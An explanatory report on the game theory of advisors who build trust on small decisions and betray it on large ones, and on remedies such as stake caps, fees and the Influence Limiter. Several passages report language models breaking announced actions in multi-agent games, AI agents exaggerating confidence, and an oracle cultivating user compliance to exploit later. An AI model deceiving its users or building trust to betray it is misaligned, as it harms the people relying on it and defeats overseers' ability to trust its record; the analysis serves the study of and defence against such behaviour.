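# Capping the stakes of advice against advisors who build trust in order to betray it

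## How an advisor can earn trust on small matters and use it on a large one

People often make decisions on the word of someone who knows more than they do, as when an investor listens to a financial advisor or a general to an intelligence service. Game theorists model such cases as a game between a sender, who has the information, and a receiver, who hears a message and then acts. This report calls them the advisor and the client. A problem arises when the client does not know the advisor's motives and consults her many times on matters of differing importance. An advisor who means harm can give good advice while little depends on it, then lie once a decision is important enough to make lying worthwhile. One remedy is to cap how much any single decision may depend on her word. Whether a cap helps depends on how the advisor responds to it, which takes a model to work out.

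### The game

The advisor's messages are cheap talk. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* (2024) calls a message cheap when it affects payoffs only through what the client does after hearing it. Lying does not directly reduce the advisor's payoff, and the client has no enforceable contract against false messages.

Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out what such talk can achieve in a single meeting. If the two parties' interests partly overlap, the advisor gives honest but vague advice. She divides the range of possible facts into intervals and reveals only which one contains the truth. The closer their interests, the more information gets through. If their interests are directly opposed, none does, and Crawford (2019) gives a short proof in *Deceived while Rational*. If the advisor's message carried information, the client would use it to improve his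 own result, which would worsen hers. She would therefore do better to send an uninformative message, and the client, knowing this, ignores her.

A known enemy is therefore harmless, at least to a client who reasons well. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) examines repeated dealings in which the client does not know whether the advisor is a friend or an enemy. A friend always tells the truth. An enemy gains exactly what the client loses, so she tells the truth only to make a later lie believable. In Crawford's summary of the result, enemies tell the truth until a sufficiently important chance to lie comes along, and then use their reputation to deceive the client.

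Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay (2020) point out in *Starting small to communicate* that Sobel assumes the friend's honesty and does not derive it. The assumption matters because in a 2001 model by Stephen Morris, which they cite, a well-meaning advisor sometimes holds back the truth to avoid looking biased and losing influence later.

Many real advisors are opportunists, who fall between friends and enemies. An opportunist profits from the continuing relationship, through fees or influence, but would gain more on a single occasion by lying. Unlike an enemy, she has something to lose when the relationship ends, which matters a great deal for caps.

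The stake of a decision is its weight in both parties' payoffs. Atakan and colleagues write each player's total payoff as a weighted sum over the periods, so a decision with a stake of 10 counts as much as ten ordinary ones. A peak decision is one whose stake is far above the usual. After each decision and before the next, the client learns whether the advisor's message was true. The right answers are independent of one another, so the client can use old messages only as evidence about the advisor's motives.

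In Sobel's account, an advisor can show that she is reliable only by what she does, so her conduct is the client's only security. She benefits from building credibility by supplying accurate and valuable information over a long time, and Sobel takes this as a justification for long-term arrangements without binding contracts. An advisor who means the client harm has the same incentive. Salonen and Wiberg (1987), in *Reputation Pays*, paraphrase Sobel as showing that an enemy gains future opportunities by behaving like a friend, and that partnerships last until someone exploits the trust. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) likewise describe the usual pattern as early trust-building followed by exploitation, which destroys trust from then on. *The Confidence Game* (2026), on people delegating decisions to AI systems, cites Sobel for the point that repeated dealings can make a sender more honest while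 she builds credibility.

### What a clean record proves

During the Second World War, the Soviet Union's most important spy network, the Red Orchestra, reported to Moscow by radio. The Germans gained control of it and persuaded some of its members to work for them. They kept the transmitters running rather than shutting them down, in what they called a *Funkspiel*, or radio game, and at least in the beginning the reports they sent were accurate and important. They probably wanted to keep Moscow's confidence high and mislead it at a key moment. Moscow knew that an enemy could locate a radio transmitter, so it had reason to wonder who was sending the reports and how much their accuracy should reassure it.

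By Bayes' rule, the odds that the advisor is a friend after some record of messages equal the prior odds multiplied by the ratio of the chance that a friend would produce this record to the chance that an enemy would. A friend always produces a clean record, so the ratio for a clean record depends only on how often an enemy would produce one.

Suppose an advisor is equally likely to be a friend, who always tells the truth, or an enemy, who lies half the time whatever the stake. An enemy has a 1 in 1,024 chance of sending ten true messages in a row, so ten true messages raise the odds of a friend to 1,024 to 1, a probability of 99.9%. If an enemy would lie only one time in ten, she gets through ten messages without a lie about 35% of the time, and the same record raises the probability of a friend to just 74%. If an enemy tells the truth on every small matter, she is as certain as a friend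 to produce a clean record, so the probability stays at 50% however many small matters she advises on.

The error matters most at the peak decision. A client who wrongly assumes that enemies lie at random half the time will estimate the chance of a false message there at about 1 in 2,000. If enemies wait for the peak and then lie, the true chance is 1 in 2, which makes the message useless for answering a yes-or-no question.

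If every enemy waited until the highest-stakes decision to lie, a client who realized this would ignore the advice on that decision. An enemy who had waited would then gain nothing from the good advice they gave earlier, and would have done better to lie about something small. So if clients reason well, some enemies must lie early, which makes good advice on the early decisions modest evidence that an advisor is a friend.

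A game with two decisions shows when an enemy does better to earn trust on a small matter and betray it on a large one. The first decision has a stake of 1 and the second a stake of W. For each, the correct answer is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The client answers with any number from 0 to 1 and loses the stake times the squared distance between his answer and the correct one. An enemy gains whatever the client loses. At the start, the advisor is equally likely to be a friend or an enemy.

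With this rule, a client who thinks a message is false with probability d does best to place his answer at a distance d from it. He then loses d² times the stake if the message was true and (1 − d)² times the stake if it was false. Once he has caught a lie, he ignores the advisor, answers one half and loses a quarter of the stake.

On the last decision an enemy with a clean record has no future to protect, so she lies. If the client by then believes with probability f that she is a friend, her lie earns her W × f². On the first decision she compares two totals. Lying brings (1 − d)² now and W/4 later. Telling the truth brings d² now and W × f² later. In equilibrium she must be indifferent, because if either course were clearly better every enemy would take it and the client would adjust. Setting the two totals equal, with f = 0.5/(1 − d) from Bayes' rule, gives these results:

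| Stake of the last decision | Chance that an enemy lies on the first | Client's belief in a friend after a true first message |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68% | 76% |
| 10 | 25% | 57% |
| 100 | 4% | 51% |

The larger the decision ahead, the more likely an enemy is to tell the truth on small matters first, and the weaker a clean record is as evidence that an advisor is honest. If a stake of 100 is still to come, the client learns almost nothing from a true message about a stake of 1. These figures assume that players calculate perfectly and expect each other to do the same, which may well not be true of people playing the game in a laboratory.

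An advisor may also betray trust because the relationship is about to end, even if the stakes never rise. In an example from Salonen and Wiberg, a board must fill a post for five equally important terms. A safe candidate is always worth 0.5 to the board. An abler candidate is worth 1 if she follows the policy the board likes and 0 if she follows the other, and the board thinks there is a one-in-three chance that she prefers the same policy it does. For a single term, the board would choose the safe candidate, because the abler one's expected value is only a third.

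The board hires the abler candidate for the first four of five terms. She follows its policy in the first three whether or not she likes it, so the board's belief that she likes it stays at one third. In the fourth term, a candidate who dislikes the policy follows it with probability one half. If the board sees her follow it, its belief rises to one half. The board is then indifferent between the two candidates for the last term, in which she would do as she pleases.

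The ill-disposed candidate in this story is an opportunist. A term in office doing as she likes is worth 3 to her, a term in office pleasing the board 2, and a term out of office 1. Her patience benefits the board, which for three terms gets 1 instead of the 0.5 the safe candidate would have given it. Salonen and Wiberg remark that the board is better off not knowing her type. An enemy who waits also benefits her client, up to a point, because her honest advice on small matters is real help that the client keeps.

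Because honest advisors also make mistakes, a lie often doesn't come to light at once, although we have assumed so far that it does. With market insiders and financial gurus in mind, Benabou and Laroque (1992), in *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets*, extended Sobel's model to advisors whose own information is imperfect. They found that an opportunist can then manipulate prices repeatedly without anyone ever fully finding her out.

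Suppose a friend's forecasts are right nine times in ten, and the client assumes that an enemy's are right half the time. If the client starts from even odds and sees ten correct forecasts followed by a wrong one, Bayes' rule still gives a probability of nearly 99% that the advisor is a friend. In Sobel's setting, a single false message would have reduced that probability to zero. A liar in a noisy setting can keep some of her credibility after a lie, so a model in which each advisor lies only once may understate how much she can take from the client.

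### What a cap could do

A cap is a limit on the stake of any single decision that the client makes on the advisor's word. If a decision exceeds the cap, the client can split it and use the advice for only one part, or settle the excess some other way. The cap applies regardless of the advisor's record, which makes it appealing if a clean record proves little.

A cap on stakes might deter the lie altogether. Suppose an opportunist values the rest of the relationship at 9 and would gain the full stake by lying. If the stake is 100, she lies and accepts the break. If no decision that rests on her word ever exceeds 8, she never has a reason to lie. This deterrence only works on an advisor with something to lose. An enemy gets nothing from an honest relationship. Each true message that the client acts on leaves her worse off, and she accepts that only so that she can lie later, so no cap above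 zero will keep her honest for good.

A cap may still limit the damage an enemy does. In the earlier game with two decisions, with stakes of 1 and 100, suppose a trusting client takes each message at its word until he catches a lie. An enemy waits for the second decision and takes 100 from him. If he caps his reliance at 10 and answers one half on the remaining 90, the enemy still waits, because taking 10 later is better for her than taking 1 at once plus the 2.5 she would get on that 10 after he stopped listening. The client loses 10 to the lie and 22.5 on the part he decides unaided, a total of 32.5 instead of 100.

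A cap may instead make the enemy lie earlier, when less is at stake. This happens with a client who calculates, as the table shows when read from the bottom up. Lowering the last stake from 100 to 10 raises the chance that an enemy lies on the first, small decision from 4% to 25%, because she has less to wait for. If she lies then, she reveals herself when the stake is only 1, and the client knows to disregard her on the large decision. With the trusting client, the enemy stops waiting only once the last stake falls below 4/3, which is hardly more than the stake of an ordinary decision.

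The client has to choose his cap without knowing whether his advisor is a friend. If she is, he loses 22.5 with the cap of 10, whereas he would have lost nothing by following her advice on the whole of the large decision.

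## The case for a cap low enough that lying never pays

A cap deters an opportunist if no single lie can gain her more than the future income she would lose by it.

The argument is strongest when everyone knows the advisor is an opportunist. Özyurt (2017), in *Deception, Exploitation and Lifespan of Buyer-Seller Relationship in Experience Goods Markets*, studied an expert who knows whether a customer needs a treatment and is tempted to recommend it either way. If customers know the expert is an opportunist, he can do no better than to always be honest, but if they believe he may be honest by nature, he can build a reputation and exploit them.

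### When honesty pays

Suppose that the stake x varies at random from one decision to the next, always with the same probabilities. With a cap of c, the client relies on the advisor for min(x, c), the smaller of the stake and the cap. The advisor earns f per unit of this amount if she is honest and f + g per unit if she lies. The client discovers any lie before the next decision and never listens to her again, so she earns nothing from then on.

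Take a decision on which y units rest on her word. If she is honest, she earns fy now and keeps her position. Each later decision will bring her f × E[min(x, c)], where E stands for the average over all the stakes that may come up. She multiplies the next decision's income by the discount factor d, the one after that by d², and so on, and the sum d + d² + d³ + … comes to d/(1 − d). Honesty is therefore worth

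fy + d/(1 − d) × f × E[min(x, c)].

A lie is worth fy + gy, with nothing to follow. Since fy appears in both totals, she prefers honesty if gy is no more than her future income. That income is the same whatever is at stake today, while the gain from lying grows with y. The temptation peaks when y is as large as the cap allows, so honesty always pays if

g × c ≤ d/(1 − d) × f × E[min(x, c)].

If we write K for df/((1 − d)g), this becomes c ≤ K × E[min(x, c)]. The largest amount that ever depends on her advice can be at most K times the average amount. K is high if she is patient, if honest work pays well, or if lying earns her little extra.

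Suppose 99 decisions in 100 have a stake of 1, the other has a stake of 100, and f is half of g. For any cap c between 1 and 100, the average amount that depends on her advice is 0.99 + 0.01c. Substituting this into the condition and solving for c gives a highest safe cap of 0.99K/(1 − 0.01K).

| Discount factor | K | Highest safe cap | Share of total stake removed from advice |
|---|---|---|---|
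| 0.90 | 4.5 | 4.7 | 48% |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 10.4 | 45% |
| 0.99 | 49.5 | 97 | 1.5% |

The caps in the upper two rows remove a large share of the total stake from the advisor's advice because peak decisions, though rare, account for just over half of that total. The cap of 4.7 removes 48%, which is hardly better than if the client had ignored her on peak decisions altogether.

If this advisor's discount factor were above roughly 0.9901, she would be honest even about a stake of 100, and the client would need no cap. But he can't observe her discount factor. If he assumes it is 0.99 when it is really 0.95, he sets the cap at 97 instead of 10.4, and she lies at the first peak. If he makes the opposite mistake, he gives up 45% of the stake when 1.5% would have been enough.

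The highest safe cap also depends on how often he consults her, because the discount factor applies from one decision to the next. At an interest rate of 5% a year, consulting her once a year gives a discount factor of about 0.952 and a highest safe cap of 11. If he consults her every week on decisions of the same kind, the discount factor is about 0.999 and he needs no cap.

### Why smaller stakes may not help

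If a client gives the advisor's word less weight in everything, cutting every stake to a tenth, she has as much reason to lie as before, because her gain from lying and her future income shrink by the same proportion. At a discount factor of 0.90, with g equal to 1, a lie about a peak decision would have gained her 100 against a future income worth 9. After the cut, it gains her 10 against a future income worth 0.9. A cap works because it lowers the stakes of peak decisions and leaves ordinary ones unchanged.

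A cap takes away some of the advisor's future income, which is what deters her from lying. With the cap of 4.7, her future is worth only 4.7 to her instead of 9, because she now earns almost nothing extra from peak decisions. The client has to lower the cap until her gain from lying is no larger than the future income she would lose, which also shrinks as the cap falls.

If K is below 1, no positive cap satisfies the condition, because the average of min(x, c) can't exceed c. In the example, this happens when the discount factor is below two thirds. An advisor that impatient would lie even if every decision had the same stake, however small. If K is 1 or more, some cap always works, because a cap at or below the smallest stake gives every decision the same stake.

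*A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms* (Rotemberg and Saloner, 1984) showed that cartels have to solve the same problem. In its basic model, each firm can undercut the agreed price slightly and take the whole market for one period, after which everyone competes and nobody makes a profit. Demand varies at random, and the firms observe it before they set their prices. A firm gives up the same expected future profits whenever it cheats, but it gains most by cheating in a boom. The most profitable agreement that the firms will keep therefore limits each firm's profit in booms by lowering the price.

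Their firms' profits correspond to the stakes here. With N equal firms, a firm that cheats gains N − 1 times the profit it would have earned by keeping to the agreement, so f is 1 and g is N − 1. At a discount factor of 0.90, K falls below 1 with more than ten firms, and then no limit on profits can sustain the cartel.

There is some evidence that firms behave like this. Rotemberg and Saloner found that price wars among American railroads in the 1880s and carmakers in the 1950s came when demand was high, not in recessions as industry lore has it. Cement prices also tended to fall in booms and rise in recessions. This is only indirect support for a cap on the stakes of advice, since firms can watch each other's prices far more easily than most clients can check what an advisor tells them.

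### Paying for honesty

The earlier example, in which a cap of 8 kept an opportunist honest, assumed that she valued the rest of the relationship at 9 whatever the cap. That assumption is reasonable if the client pays her a fixed fee, but not if he pays her in proportion to the stakes.

Suppose he pays her F per decision for as long as he retains her, however much rests on her advice. Her future income is then d/(1 − d) × F, and she never gains by lying if g × c is no more than that. This income no longer depends on the cap, so he can lower the cap without reducing what she stands to lose, and a low enough cap always works.

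To compare the two kinds of pay, let the fee F be 0.995, which is what she would have averaged on commission without a cap. Switching from commission to this fee raises the highest safe cap from 4.7 to 9.0 at a discount factor of 0.90, and from 10.4 to 18.9 at 0.95. At 0.50, where no cap works under commission, a cap of 0.995 works under the fee. The client gets less for the same fee, however, because he uses her advice on only part of what is at stake, which is half at 0.50.

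He could also raise her pay and leave the stakes alone. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, analyzed this approach for firms that promise a quality buyers can't check before they buy. A firm that cheats saves on production once and then loses all its customers, because buyers in the model tell one another. At a fully competitive price, a firm makes no more from its customers than it could make elsewhere, so it loses nothing when they leave, and it always cheats. It keeps its promise only if buyers pay a premium whose value over the years exceeds the gain from cheating once.

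Klein and Leffler compare the premium to "protection money", and they quote Adam Smith's remark that goldsmiths and jewellers earn high wages because people trust them with precious metals. They show that a large enough premium deters cheating, even though a cheat also collects the higher price, unless the cheating firm can expand its output enormously. At an interest rate of 5%, the expansion would have to be more than 20 times the output of an honest firm.

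So f should count only what an advisor earns beyond her next best occupation. If she could replace the client tomorrow on the same terms, f and K are both zero, and no cap will keep her honest. Raising f can make a cap unnecessary. At a discount factor of 0.95, the client in the example could rely on her fully by raising her commission from 0.5 to about 2.65 per unit of stake. Whether he should depends on how much he values good advice on the peak decisions, which the condition does not include.

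A deposit that the advisor forfeits when she lies would also help deter her from lying. Klein and Leffler describe franchisers who own the land on which a franchisee builds. If the franchiser ends the contract, the franchisee loses much of what it spent on fixtures. The threat of that loss can take the place of a premium.

### Advisors whom a cap does not deter

No cap deters an enemy, whose f is negative because each honest message costs her something.

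Not every liar lies for gain, either. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had three language models play six games in groups of five, for ten rounds each. In every round, each agent made a private plan, announced an action to the others, and then acted. How often a model broke its announcements depended heavily on the game. When all five agents ran on the same model, Claude Opus 4.6 broke none of its announcements in one game and 62% in another, while GPT-5.2 ranged from 15% to 97%. This fits the opportunist's pattern, in which honesty depends on circumstances, and it is a reason not to rely on a clean record from one setting in another.

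But some of these lies seem to have had no purpose. In the Diner's Dilemma, one of the games tested, a group splits the bill equally and each diner is tempted to order the expensive dish. Llama 4 Maverick ordered a different dish from the one it had announced 98% of the time, mostly by announcing the expensive dish and ordering the cheap one. A cap set by comparing gains and losses does not deter an advisor that behaves like that.

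An advisor who does calculate also considers her chance of being caught. If only a fraction q of lies comes to light, a lie puts only that fraction of her future income at risk, and K shrinks to q times its former value. In the example with a discount factor of 0.90, no cap works if fewer than 22% of lies come to light. The deterrent weakens further if lies come to light late.

Sometimes a client can't catch a lying advisor because he trusts her. In *The Confidence Game*, an AI agent states how confident it is that it can do a task, and a user then decides whether to pay it a fee to try. The agent keeps the fee even if it fails. If the user believed that every agent reported its confidence honestly, they would attribute any failure to bad luck, and an agent that exaggerated would keep its reputation for honesty. Honest reporting therefore can't be an equilibrium in either of the game's two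 periods. To deter exaggeration, the user would have to penalize failures they believed were innocent, and capping the size of the tasks would not change that.

On the last decision of the relationship, the advisor has no future income to lose, so she lies whatever the cap. If both sides know which decision is the last, and the client knows that she is an opportunist, he will ignore her advice on it. She then has nothing to lose by lying on the decision before, so he ignores her then too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier decision. Klein and Leffler make this point about firms with a known closing date, and conclude that no premium is large enough to secure quality from them.

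In practice the collapse is rarely complete. Klein and Leffler note that it requires a definite date after which the firm will stop producing, and that a premium can still work if buyers know only that every firm closes some day. Uncertainty about motives also helps. The board got three good terms out of five from a candidate whose preferences it did not know.

Still, an uncertain end can lower the safe cap a lot. Suppose the advisor's discount factor is 0.99 and each decision has a 5% chance of being the last. She then values the next decision's income at 0.99 × 0.95, or about 0.94, of its full amount, and the highest safe cap drops from 97 to 8.5. If she privately knows that she is about to retire, even 8.5 is far too high. The client could promise to pay her once he has seen how her final advice turned out, but she would have to trust him to do so.

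### Whether the client would really stop listening

The argument so far assumes that the client stops listening for good after a lie. But if an opportunist's advice was worth having before the lie, it is worth having afterwards, provided she again has a reason to be honest. She wants her income back and he wants her information, so both would gain by agreeing to forget the lie. If she foresees this, his threat to stop listening no longer deters her from lying.

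In *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, Farrell and Maskin (1989) raised this objection to punishments that hurt the innocent party as well as the guilty one. Game theorists had usually asked only whether either player, acting alone, would want to abandon a punishment once it was due. Permanent distrust passes that test, because the advisor has no reason to be informative if the client will ignore her, and the client has no reason to listen if she will be uninformative. But they could both do better by acting together. Farrell and Maskin call an agreement weakly renegotiation-proof if it never puts the players in a position where both would prefer another position that the same agreement provides for.

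Kivinen and Kuzmics (2026), in *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk*, applied this test to repeated advice. They have in mind a politician and a long-serving official, as in the television comedy *Yes Minister*. The politician can't dismiss the official and has nobody else to ask. If the official is patient enough, the threat of permanent distrust could in theory secure completely honest advice, which the politician could use entirely for his own ends. Kivinen and Kuzmics prove that no renegotiation-proof agreement gives him that much, or comes arbitrarily close, however patient the two are. The proof assumes only that the politician has a different best action in each state of the world, and that the official sometimes wants him to take another one.

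The client will punish the advisor for a lie only if doing so leaves him at least as well off as he was before she lied. If he was already getting perfect advice and using all of it for himself, only continuing the same arrangement would serve him equally well. That would not punish the advisor, because she would be as free to lie as she was the first time.

The client can make his threat credible by accepting less from the start. In Kivinen and Kuzmics's simplest example, he answers a series of yes-or-no questions. He scores 1 for each right answer, and the advisor scores 1 whenever the client answers yes. The right answer is no two times in three. Without advice, he would always answer no and average 2/3. If he always followed honest advice, he would average 1. Under a renegotiation-proof agreement, his average can approach at most 5/6, so he gets at most half of what her advice could have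 added.

To get there, he follows her honest advice three quarters of the time and answers yes, as she would like, the rest of the time. She then averages 1/2. If she lies, he spends a while following her advice only half the time and otherwise answering no. He still averages 5/6 during this period if she tells the truth, so he has little reason to end it early. If she keeps lying, she averages at most 1/2, which is no better than before. His concessions resemble Klein and Leffler's premium, except that they consist of wrong answers rather than money.

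The loss is sometimes smaller. Kivinen and Kuzmics also study the standard case in which the client chooses a number and the advisor always wants a higher number than he does. They calculate that the client can keep about 80% of the value of honest advice, however strong her bias.

Their decisions all carry the same weight, so the theorem doesn't say how far a cap would have to fall. The deterrence condition gives an idea. If the client relents after n decisions, the sum d + d² + … stops at the nth term, and K shrinks by a factor of 1 − dⁿ. In the earlier example, with the advisor on commission, the highest safe caps become:

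| Discount factor | Distrust forever | Distrust for 10 decisions | Distrust for 5 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 4.7 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| 0.95 | 10.4 | 3.9 | 2.2 |
| 0.99 | 97 | 4.9 | 2.5 |

The patient advisor, who hardly needed a cap when distrust was permanent, now needs one almost as tight as the others do. Her patience helped only because she cared about losing income far in the future, and she keeps that income if the client forgives her. If he starts taking advice again after two decisions, no cap works in any of the three rows. Even these figures may be too optimistic, because going without advice for ten decisions hurts the client too, and he might not wait that long.

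Some other relationships escape this problem. *Renegotiation-proof equilibria in repeated prisoners' dilemma* shows that patient players of that game can sustain full cooperation, because the injured player gains from carrying out the punishment. A client gains nothing by merely ceasing to listen, but he might gain from punishing the advisor if she could pay him a fine. *Renegotiation Proof Relational Contracts* (2013) explains that the punishment wastes nothing when a cheat pays the other side and normal dealings resume at once. The chance to renegotiate before the payment therefore does no harm. An advisor would pay any fine up to the value of being heard again, and a fine of that size deters her as well as permanent distrust would, so the original safe caps apply again.

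They also apply if the client can easily find another advisor, a possibility that Kivinen and Kuzmics rule out by assumption. He then loses little by dismissing a liar and has no reason to take her back. The same is true if a lie convinces him that she is an enemy, as it does in Sobel's model. So the threat of permanent distrust is most believable against enemies, whom no cap deters, and least believable against an advisor whom he knows to be an opportunist and can't replace.

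## The case for a limit that grows with what the advisor has earned

Fees and threats won't keep an advisor honest forever if she intends to betray her client, so a client who fears betrayal needs to limit how much an advisor can take from him. A low fixed cap does this, but it also deprives him of good advice on every large decision for as long as he employs her. He would do better with a cap that starts low and rises as she proves useful, if he could stop a treacherous advisor from waiting for it to rise.

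### A cap that rises on a schedule

Suppose that an enemy can betray the client only once, because he stops listening when he catches a lie. Suppose also that he can always bring her a decision as large as the cap allows, as an investor can when he chooses how much money to entrust to an advisor. If she lies now, she gains the present cap. If she waits a period and then lies, her gain is worth the next cap multiplied by her discount factor d. Waiting is better for her only if the cap grows by more than a factor of 1/d in that period, so the client can remove her reason to wait by never raising it faster than that.

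At a discount factor of 0.95, the cap can rise by about 5.3% per decision, so it takes about 90 decisions to go from 1 to 100. However long an enemy waits, her gain is worth no more to her than the 1 she could have taken at the start. But if she turns out to be a friend and every decision has a stake of 100, the client uses her advice on only about a fifth of what is at stake in those 90 decisions.

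This bound is conservative because it leaves out what an enemy loses by telling the truth. In the game from the first section, an enemy whose client believes her loses a quarter of the stake when she tells the truth and gains three quarters when she lies, compared with being ignored. She therefore benefits from waiting to lie only if the cap rises by more than a factor of 4/(3d) per decision. When d is 0.95, that is a rise of 40% per decision, and the cap could reach 100 after about 14 decisions. But a swindler who wants the client's money and doesn't mind helping him in the meantime would wait under such a schedule, so the client needs the slower schedule against her.

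An advisor who profits from honest work is even more willing to delay betrayal. *Starting Small in Project Choice* (Hua and Watson, 2022) studies a manager who decides how important a project to give a worker of unknown character. In each period the worker either cooperates, which pays both of them in proportion to the project's importance, or betrays the manager. Betrayal pays the worker x times as much as one period's cooperation and ends the relationship. Only the worker knows x. A worker is indifferent between betraying now and one period later if the project's importance rises by a factor of (1 − 1/x)/d, where d is the discount factor per period.

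When x is very large, this factor is close to 1/d. With a discount factor of 0.95 and an x of 40, the factor is only 1.026, and the rise from 1 to 100 takes about 177 decisions. If x is 20 or less, the worker will cooperate forever at constant stakes, so the manager doesn't need to expose him.

Sobel's 1985 paper includes a similar model, in which a lender chooses the size of each loan and the borrower, who may be a friend or an enemy, either invests the money or defaults. The loans grow gradually in that model too. Starting small can allow a relationship that would otherwise be impossible. In Hua and Watson's model, a manager who could choose only between full trust and none would never trust anyone if trustworthy workers were rare enough. If he can adjust the stakes, some cooperation is possible however rare trustworthy workers are. In one example, he starts at about 30% of full stakes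 if a third of workers are trustworthy, and at about 17% if a fifth are.

### Patience helps with an opportunist and hurts with an enemy

A patient opportunist is easy to deter because she cares about the income she would lose, but patience makes an enemy hard to expose, since she is willing to wait for a larger prize.

The difference also appears under a fixed cap. In the earlier example, 99 decisions in 100 have a stake of 1 and the other has a stake of 100. An enemy can lie about an ordinary decision now and gain 1, or wait for a peak and gain the cap. If she loses nothing by being honest, waiting for the next peak is worth 0.01d/(1 − 0.99d) times the cap, and she waits if that value is more than 1. The table compares the highest cap at which she would still lie at once with the highest cap that deters the opportunist on commission.

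| Discount factor | Highest cap that keeps the opportunist honest | Highest cap at which an enemy won't wait for a peak | Decisions needed to raise a cap from 1 to 100 on the 1/d schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 4.7 | 12.1 | 44 |
| 0.95 | 10.4 | 6.3 | 90 |
| 0.99 | 97 | 2.0 | 458 |

A client who knows only that the discount factor is between 0.90 and 0.99 could set the cap at 2. An opportunist would then be honest, and an enemy would reveal herself with her first message, usually causing him a loss of 1. But he would also give up nearly all the help a friend could give him on peak decisions.

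Consulting an enemy more often doesn't speed up the schedule, although moving from yearly to weekly consultations made a cap unnecessary with the opportunist. The cap for an enemy can grow no faster in calendar time than her money would grow in a bank. At an interest rate of 5% a year, the cap would take 94 years to grow from 1 to 100, whether the client asks for advice once a year or every day.

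A risk that the relationship will end makes an opportunist harder to deter, but it lets the cap for an enemy rise faster. With a discount factor of 0.99, the cap can rise from 1 to 100 in about 75 decisions if each decision has a 5% chance of being the last, compared with 458 if there is no such risk.

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) also finds that patience makes an advisor more dangerous. In its model, an oracle advises a user and can build up the user's compliance to use later. An oracle that is too impatient, with a discount factor below a certain threshold, never does this.

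### Whether the client would keep to the schedule

A schedule that rises slowly enough should make an enemy lie at once. But if the advisor hasn't lied by the second decision, the client may conclude that she is a friend and see no reason to keep raising the stakes slowly. Hua and Watson describe an equilibrium in which every untrustworthy worker betrays the manager in the first period. After one period of cooperation, the manager is certain that the worker is trustworthy and would like to go straight to full stakes. An untrustworthy worker who foresaw this would cooperate once, then betray the manager once the stakes are full.

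The schedule therefore works best for a client who can bind himself to it, for instance through a written rule that he can't easily change. *Starting Small and Commitment* finds that in the best equilibria of a similar partnership, the stakes grow over time and the types separate quickly. It contrasts this with the case where the partners can renegotiate.

Hua and Watson asked which equilibria survive if the manager can revise the plan in any period. In those equilibria, the stakes rise gradually and the untrustworthy workers betray the manager a few at a time, starting with those who have the most to gain. The manager never learns enough in one period to justify jumping to much higher stakes. However, the last untrustworthy workers wait until the stakes are almost at their maximum. A client without the discipline to follow a schedule can still start small, but some of the betrayals he suffers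 will be large.

### The Influence Limiter

A schedule that raises the limit over time requires the client to guess how patient an enemy is. He can avoid guessing by raising the limit only as the advisor does him good. *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* (Resnick and Sami, 2008) summarizes a method of this kind, the Influence Limiter, which Resnick and Sami introduced in 2007.

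Resnick and Sami designed their limit for recommender systems, which use people's ratings of films, books or articles to predict what someone else will like. Good predictions help users, but sellers benefit from favourable ones and may try to manipulate them. Resnick and Sami mention a side market where people could pay to have their articles rated highly on the website Digg. An attacker can also open many accounts and rate from all of them.

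The Influence Limiter keeps an account for each rater with respect to one user, called the target. Each rating of an item moves the system's prediction of how much the target will like that item. If the target later rates the item too, the system compares the prediction's error just before and just after each rater's contribution. It credits the rater with any reduction in error and debits the rater for any increase. The more a rating moved the prediction, the larger the credit or debit can be.

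Before a rater's next contribution takes effect, the system limits her influence so that the contribution can do no more harm than her net credit so far plus a small allowance, c/n. A new rater has no credit, so she can do at most c/n of harm. A rater who has done a lot of good gets more influence, but if she uses it to mislead the target, she can only undo the good she has done and use up the allowance, so her net credit never falls below −c/n.

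An attacker with n accounts can therefore do net damage of at most n × c/n, which is c. Resnick and Sami call a system (n, c)-robust if an attacker with up to n fake identities can do at most c of immediate damage in total across all items. The Influence Limiter achieves this for any n and c, under mild technical assumptions about the attack. It needs no assumption about how many raters are honest, and it works without payments or fines. Raters who want as much influence as possible also do best by rating honestly, because accurate ratings earn the most credit.

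Resnick and Sami contrast their method with voting schemes that put a fixed limit on how far each participant can shift any single outcome. Their method limits net damage over all items, so it can give a useful rater more influence over time and waste less of what honest raters know.

### A run with numbers

Suppose the target will either like a film (1) or not (0), and the system predicts 0.5 without the rater's help. Error is the squared distance between the prediction and the truth, so the error without help is 0.25. The allowance is 0.01, as it would be if c were 1 and n were 100.

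If the system moves its prediction by s towards the rater's opinion, the error falls by s − s² when she is right and rises by s + s² when she is wrong. The system therefore chooses the largest s, up to 0.5, for which s + s² is within her limit. For a rater who is always right, the limit grows as follows:

| Film | Most harm she may do | Prediction when she recommends the film | Credit for being right |
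|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.010 | 0.510 | 0.010 |
| 2nd | 0.020 | 0.519 | 0.019 |
| 4th | 0.075 | 0.570 | 0.065 |
| 6th | 0.249 | 0.706 | 0.164 |
| 8th | 0.628 | 0.937 | 0.246 |
| 9th | 0.874 | 1.000 | 0.250 |

Her limit almost doubles with each of the first few films. A small shift in the prediction adds nearly as much to a rater's limit when it is right as it subtracts when it is wrong, so a new rater gains influence quickly. From the ninth film on, the system fully adopts her opinion.

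Now suppose she was an enemy all along and lies about the ninth film. The system predicts 1, the truth is 0, and the error is 1 instead of 0.25. Her limit falls by 0.75, to 0.124. If she lies again, she can do at most 0.124 more harm, and then she has no influence left. Her eight honest ratings did good worth 0.864 and her two lies did harm worth 0.874, so the target is worse off by 0.01 than if the system had never listened to her.

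She would have got the same 0.01 by lying about the first film, so she gains nothing by waiting. Waiting longer would only mean doing the target more good first. Unlike the scheduled cap, the limit works however long an enemy is willing to wait.

The limit doesn't deter an attacker who wants to promote one particular film, because she may think it worth giving eight honest ratings first. But the method ensures that the target roughly breaks even on such a rater, which is enough for someone who expects enemies.

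### What the limit costs in honest advice

If the rater in this example is honest, the system would have made no errors had it adopted her opinion from the start. With the limit, its errors on the first eight films add up to 1.14, compared with 2 if it had ignored her. After that, the limit causes no further errors.

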